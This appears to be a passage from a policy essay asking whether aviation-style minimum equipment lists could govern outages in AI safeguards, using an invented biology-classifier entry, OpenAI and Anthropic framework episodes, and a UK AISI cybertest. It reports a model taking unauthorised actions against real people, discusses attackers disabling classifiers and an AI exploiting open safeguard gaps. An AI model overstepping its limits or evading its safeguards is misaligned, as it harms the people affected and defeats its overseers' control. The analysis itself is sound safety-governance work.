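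The rule on halting development was tested a few weeks later, with a different model. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, an upcoming model. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not yet meet its new security controls and let the rest continue. It may have thought these controls met the requirement to specify Critical safeguards, but it did not say so in the announcement.

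OpenAI also said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August the company was still rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release. It released Astra two days later (*Safety overview*, 2026), 27 days after first announcing that it could not rule out that rating.

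OpenAI accepted substantial delays. After the break-in, it stopped research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI also estimated that its expanded monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. The framework did not spell out most of these steps, so a reader could not have predicted them from the text alone.

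Anthropic's record also relies partly on self-reporting. When it reviewed its first year under the policy, Anthropic disclosed four kinds of shortfall, including tests that lacked some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, as well as the late evaluations. It judged that these shortfalls posed minimal risk. The current policy adds a roughly annual third-party review of whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not of whether its decisions were safe. As with the 13 cases that American Airlines disclosed, readers cannot tell from the number of shortfalls Anthropic reported how many it missed.

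## Whether an aviation-style list could govern exceptions to AI safeguards

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to govern AI safeguards with a minimum equipment list (MEL), so critics have not yet examined the comparison below.

The closest argument, which Harding made in February 2026, is about ordinary software. Harding argued that software teams should decide in advance which faults they can run with, set an expiry date for each exception and write down the steps that compensate for it. Deciding in advance matters because the person on duty is in a bad position to judge. An engineer who must choose at 3 a.m. whether to shut down a profitable service is under much the same pressure as a captain with a full aircraft and blank fuel gauges. A list doesn't remove that pressure, as the Air Canada flight showed, but it gives the engineer a written reason to refuse to keep the service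 running.

Some work on AI safety also borrows from aviation. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) drew on aviation software, nuclear energy and other fields to propose rules on safety documents and legal liability for AI developers. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, came closer to the idea behind an MEL. They analysed an imaginary developer, based on public documents, that uses an AI agent to write its own code. One of their rules requires safeguards to match the model's abilities at all times. If the model's abilities exceed what the safeguards can cover, the developer must notice and either upgrade the safeguards or limit the model to what the existing ones can cover.

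An airline follows the same logic when it keeps an aircraft without working radar away from storms. Carlucci and colleagues had in mind a model that becomes too capable for its safeguards, but a broken safeguard also leaves a model with too little protection. Their rule has no deadline, so a developer could run a confined model with inadequate safeguards for years.

### An invented entry for a broken classifier

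Suppose a developer offers a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. One classifier screens users' requests, another screens the model's answers, and either can block an exchange. The table shows a possible list entry for when one of the classifiers fails. The developer, numbers and conditions are invented.

| Part of the entry | Invented condition |
|---|---|
| Item | Misuse classifier for biology |
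| Number installed | 2 |
| Number required | 1 |
| Definition of inoperative | It stops, or it catches less than 90% of a fixed set of dangerous test requests (95% is normal) |
| (M) procedure | Within 30 minutes, engineers run the full test on the other classifier, then repeat it every six hours |
| (O) procedure | The service sends biology questions from unverified users to an older, weaker model, and verifies no new users |
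| Who loses access | Unverified users lose the new model for biology; verified laboratories keep it |
| Repair interval | 72 hours from the failed test |
| Extension | One, of up to 72 hours, if an outside auditor agrees first |
| Notice | To the safety officer at once, to the auditor within 24 hours, to the public after the repair |
| No deferral allowed | The other classifier, the conversation logs, the automatic cut-off, and protection against theft of the model |

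The hardest part of the list to write may be the definition of a fault. EASA's *ED Decision 2020/012/R* (2020) counts an item as inoperative if it does not do its job or does not consistently function as approved. A blank fuel gauge clearly meets that definition, but a classifier may keep running while it gets worse, so someone has to choose the point at which it counts as broken. Even a small decline matters, because a classifier that drops from catching 95% of dangerous requests to catching 90% lets twice as many through.

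If the request classifier fails its test at 10 a.m. on 3 March, the service automatically switches unverified users to the older model. Engineers must confirm by 10:30 that the answer classifier works. If they can't, the new model stops answering biology questions for everyone. The developer has until 10 a.m. on 6 March to repair the request classifier, or until 10 a.m. on 9 March with the extension. The limit is in hours, not calendar days, because the service runs all night.

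After the repair, engineers run the restored classifier over the conversations logged during the outage. They cannot take back a dangerous answer, but they may find out who received it. Airlines have no real equivalent to this check. Because the check depends on the logs, the developer is not allowed to defer fixing a fault in them.

Protection against theft is on the list for a different reason. The damage from a theft can be permanent, and in that case no repair interval is short enough. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, apply the safety engineering of systems such as flight controls to AI. They distinguish recoverable harms from unrecoverable ones, and give the loss of secret information as an example of an unrecoverable harm.

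The 72 hours is a guess, borrowed from category B. The restriction on users matters more. Suppose people send the model 1,000 dangerous requests a day, 50 of them from verified users, and each classifier misses 5% of dangerous requests, independently of the other.

| Situation | Dangerous requests to the new model per day | Share that gets past the classifiers | Dangerous answers per day | Over three days |
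|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both classifiers work | 1,000 | 0.25% | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| One is out, with no restriction | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 150 |
| One is out, and unverified users get the older model | 50 | 5% | 2.5 | 7.5 |

The restriction keeps the new model from giving more dangerous answers than usual, however long the repair takes, whereas even a one-day outage without it does as much damage as 20 normal days. This calculation depends on the older model being too weak to help anyone make a weapon. If someone shows that it can help, the entry is no longer justified, and the developer should stop using the entry immediately.

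The restriction would also annoy students and cost the developer money, which would give staff a reason to repair the classifier quickly but also tempt them not to record the fault. They could restart the classifier, run one successful test and claim another 72 hours when it failed again, as an airline can with an intermittent fault. To prevent this, the entry might treat a third failure within a month as a continuation of the first.

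### Deadlines without failure rates

Aircraft engineers can often estimate how frequently a part fails, but AI developers have far less evidence for such estimates. Carlucci and colleagues considered calculating the probability that a developer loses control of its AI, but rejected the idea because there was no established way to break such an event into steps, no catastrophic case to count, and no mature test of a model's tendency to misbehave. They declined even to rank the hazards they found, because a ranking would have falsely implied that it was based on numerical evidence.

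Bloomfield and Rushby make a related complaint about testing. Nobody understands in detail how a learned system produces its results, so evaluators try many inputs and check the outputs. They think this gives very low confidence, and they want theories that lead "from something measured to something useful".

If the classifier blocks all of 3,000 test attacks, engineers can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1 in 1,000. To be equally confident that it misses fewer than 1 in a million, they would need to run about 3 million attacks without a miss. Either result applies only to attacks that resemble those in the test, so it doesn't cover someone who invents a new way to disguise a request.

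This is a serious objection to calculated deadlines, but most of aviation's deadlines rest mainly on judgement informed by decades of flights, rather than calculation. An AI developer may have only a few months of experience with a particular model.

Keeping a list would produce some of the missing data. After 20 outages, a developer would know roughly how often its classifiers fail and whether engineers can usually fix them in 72 hours. It would know much less about the harm caused during those outages, since a person who gets a dangerous answer has good reason not to report it. The developer would therefore have to treat its deadlines as provisional and choose restrictions that still protect people if a deadline turns out to be too long.

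### Attackers and shared weaknesses

A broken radar on an aircraft doesn't make thunderstorms more likely, but people who want to misuse a model can wait for a safeguard to fail or cause the failure by flooding a classifier with traffic. If dangerous requests rose tenfold during an unrestricted outage, the hypothetical service would give 1,500 dangerous answers in three days, compared with about 900 in a normal year.

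Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that an inventory of exceptions could help attackers if a developer published it in full. They recommend publishing summaries and giving the complete data in confidence to a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute. The invented entry similarly requires notice to the auditor within a day and to the public only after the repair.

But users would soon notice that an older model was answering their biology questions, so a sound entry has to work even when attackers know about it. With the restriction in place, a tenfold rise would mean 25 dangerous answers a day instead of 500. That is still ten times the usual number, which might justify removing verified users' access as well. Because the restriction starts automatically, most people who disabled a classifier would get only a weaker model. If a developer cannot design conditions that still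 work once attackers know about them, it should not allow the deferral.

Safeguards can also share a weakness. Bloomfield and Rushby write that separately developed components make a system more reliable, but that it is very difficult to determine by how much, and that engineers cannot simply assume the components fail independently. The developer might have trained both classifiers on the same examples, so that both miss the same disguised requests. Suppose 4% of dangerous requests get past both. The service then gives 40 dangerous answers on a normal day and 50 during an unrestricted outage. The outage looks almost harmless only because the second classifier was adding so little protection.

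Engineers can measure this overlap by running the same set of known attacks through both classifiers, which is far easier than waiting for two aircraft parts to fail. The results don't cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

A wider kind of shared failure builds up slowly. Carlucci and colleagues describe how exceptions to access rules accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and AI-written code grows while review requirements stay the same. Each decision may be sensible, but they all respond to the same pressures, such as productivity and fatigue from false alarms, so they weaken control together. Carlucci and colleagues derived this pattern from published descriptions and have not confirmed that it happens inside any company.

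In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested an Anthropic model's hacking ability with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model took unauthorised actions against real people outside the test, but AISI (2026) reported no real-world harm.

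The institute made each relaxation to see what the model could do at its most capable, but the problem was their combination. *AISI's Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. A planned relaxation can also combine with an accidental one. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a separate set of incidents in which Anthropic's models ran without cyber safeguards by design and had internet access by mistake.

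A list would not necessarily have prevented the July incident, because the institute chose both settings deliberately and might have written an entry for each. To prevent it, the list would have needed a rule against using the two settings together, and entries that lapse whenever a new model arrives. Carlucci and colleagues give a general reason for making entries lapse: when a developer replaces a model, the behaviour changes overnight, but the monitoring is still set up for the old one.

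The institute's response resembled repairing an aircraft before its next flight. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, and AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most testing about two months later, after tightening internet controls, adding live monitoring and redesigning the tests. Staff must now justify internet access instead of having it by default. This is close to aviation's default rule that everything must work unless an entry in the list allows otherwise.

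### One service for every user

When an airline defers a repair on one aircraft, the others in its fleet still have that equipment working, and EASA's fleet averages depend on this. But a failure in a developer's classifier affects everybody who uses the service. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that even minor risks may become intolerable when AI repeats them at vast scale.

A developer could instead average over time. If it copied EASA's most demanding case and allowed a safeguard to be out for 1% of the year, the limit would be about 88 hours, enough for one 72-hour deferral but not its extension. However, the average would obscure the higher risk during those three days, when attackers would concentrate their attempts.

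Dividing the users works better. A developer can give different people different models, features or limits, whereas everyone on an aircraft depends on the same equipment. In the invented entry, only verified users can use the new model while one classifier is missing, and they send 5% of the dangerous requests. This depends on good vetting, because the restriction gives no protection if people can become verified with only a false name and an email address.

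Some faults should not go on the list. If researchers find a phrase that always gets past a classifier, every copy of that classifier has the flaw. Aviation corrects dangerous design flaws through airworthiness directives, not MELs. An MEL is much better suited to a safeguard that has broken and can be repaired than to one that never worked as well as its makers believed.

### A service that never takes off

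An airline uses its list before take-off, but a public AI service has no equivalent point before use. It may answer thousands of people while engineers are still working out what has failed.

The developer could treat each request as a departure. Before passing the request to the model, software would check which safeguards were working and apply the list's restrictions for any that were not. This is safer than flying in one respect, because a chatbot can stop between two messages if a safeguard fails, while an aircraft that loses its radar in the air still has to land.

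Long tasks are more like flights. An AI agent might be halfway through changing a company's database when its monitoring fails, and stopping abruptly could leave the database unusable. The list's entry for monitoring would have to state whether the agent should finish, reverse its changes or wait for a person. Training a model can also take weeks, so the developer would need to decide when to check the list again during training.

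Speed is also a problem. Carlucci and colleagues point out that developers often monitor agents' work only after a session has ended, so a warning may arrive after the new code is in use. Even if someone realises an agent must stop, the company's decision procedure can delay the order until it is too late. An entry that tells staff to "monitor closely" would therefore be as unhelpful as the general remarks the FAA forbids airlines to copy from the master list. The conditions have to take effect automatically, and people should decide only whether to lift them.

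Automation leaves out the role of the captain, who considers all the open defects together and can refuse the aircraft. The public documents that Carlucci and colleagues studied give someone the authority to widen a model's use before an audit, but no one matching authority to narrow it. Companies may have someone with that authority internally. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for unexplained alarms partly fills the gap. A developer with a list would still need to name one person who can withdraw a service when the combination of exceptions looks wrong, even if every entry has been followed.

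### No approved design to depart from

An MEL lets an airline depart from a design that a regulator has already approved, and the FAA must authorise each airline to use one. No regulator has approved a complete set of safeguards for an advanced AI model, so developers have no official standard from which to request an exception.

In Britain, this is unlikely to change soon. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the government's institute is not trying to impose requirements on developers, although it hopes to help establish practices that could later inform formal standards. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) adds that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. Without that power, it would be a weak check on developers, as the FAA would be on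 airlines if its inspectors needed permission to see their aircraft.

Approving a model by itself may not make sense. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software alone, because the danger depends on what the software does in a particular aircraft. The same language model might write poems in one product and control laboratory equipment in another. A baseline would be more useful if it described the whole service, including the model, its filters, its tools and the people who have access.

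A developer could write such a baseline for one service without waiting for a regulator, and give an auditor a copy. Air Canada's list also began as a non-binding guide for pilots. But its pilots were still getting permission to fly outside the list years after it became compulsory, so a voluntary list would probably be even weaker.

Competition makes this worse because AI developers have no common limit on how lenient their lists can be. The FAA's master lists set that limit for airlines, but an AI company that writes its own master list can make it as lenient as it likes.

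The main benefit of a voluntary list might therefore be better records. Carlucci and colleagues want auditors to see how many exceptions are open and how old they are, which current regulation does not generally require. But the audit of American Airlines showed that counts alone explain little. Someone auditing AI safeguards would also need to know which safeguards were missing, how often each had failed before, and which users were affected.

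### Rules for documents and rules for AI

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) argues that aviation's methods can apply to the documents that govern AI, but not to AI systems themselves. The aviation standard for critical software requires engineers to trace every requirement to the code and to a test, and to trace the code back to the requirements. This tracing doesn't work for a system that learns from data and may answer the same question differently each time. The text of a written policy or set of instructions stays the same until someone edits it, so a reviewer can check whether it defines success, identifies the evidence that will prove it and states when it expires.

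He models expiry on aviation's rules for software tools. If an engineer wants to reuse an approved tool and nothing has changed, the approval still holds. If the tool's surroundings have changed, the engineer must show that the differences don't matter. If the tool itself has changed, the engineer must analyse the effects and renew whatever parts of the approval no longer hold. Under the same rule, a new model would suspend the classifier entry until the developer proves that the entry's reasoning still works.

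Zietsman also proposes that a document should expire when one of its assumptions fails, even if no deadline has passed. His example is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers can verify that its neural network matches an approved table of responses, but the table assumes perfect sensors, so a perfect match is little evidence of safety if the sensors are poor. The invented entry similarly depends on the assumption that an older model is too weak to help a weapon-maker, and the developer would have to keep testing that assumption.

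To see whether governance documents already include such limits, Zietsman had five AI models score 34 documents. None had an expiry date. He designed the scoring method himself and admits this makes the results partly circular. The absence of an expiry date is easier to verify than most of what he scored, but the documents are working instructions for AI systems and cannot represent the safety policies of leading developers.

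His distinction fits the MEL quite well, since a list is also a document. He accepts that a complete document cannot force an AI system to behave and can only give people a clear occasion to step in. The same limit applies to airlines, as the TAM crash at Congonhas showed.

Bloomfield and Rushby are less willing to leave the system itself out of the analysis. They recommend surrounding AI with guards, separate components that check its behaviour and are simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly. They also want a structured argument for safety, including an active search for reasons to doubt its conclusion. In 2024, they found that corporate frameworks relied on weak tests and on adjusting the model, which they compared to a fox guarding a henhouse. A classifier is a kind of guard, but it is usually a learned system too, so it is hard to verify for the same reasons as the model. The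 automatic cut-off in the invented entry is closer to what they have in mind, because it only needs to detect a failed test and redirect the traffic, and engineers know how to verify software that simple.

A more basic doubt concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. The essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* describes how engineers build a device that must work the first time, such as a sensor for a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. They know exactly what the device should do, in what conditions, and why it will work. Nobody could write such a specification for an AI that founds and runs an innovative company, because its value lies in doing things nobody has thought of. Its author nevertheless considers this rigour the bare minimum for AGI, but does not know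 how to achieve it.

One reader of the essay suggested making AI extremely reliable at narrow tasks, even if that leaves larger problems unsolved. The author compared this to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain. Another reader pointed out that a data centre would run many copies of an AI, so the sound copies could catch the occasional bad one, much as institutions cope with unreliable people. That would work only if the copies didn't all share the same fault. A third reader proposed specifying the outcomes to prevent rather than everything the system should do, as Carlucci and colleagues also do.

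An MEL for AI would avoid part of this difficulty because it would cover only the safeguards, not everything the AI does. A developer can describe what a biology classifier should block without predicting how an AI will run a company. But an AI working against its developer could exploit an open deferral, and it might learn of the gap before the auditor did. Carlucci and colleagues exclude this kind of deliberate evasion from their analysis of gradual drift.

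An MEL also depends on the aircraft being safe when everything on it works. If a model can defeat its safeguards even when all of them are working, the developer has no safe condition to return to, and a deadline for repairing one classifier would not help. An aircraft design with that problem would not get a type certificate, so it would have no MEL.
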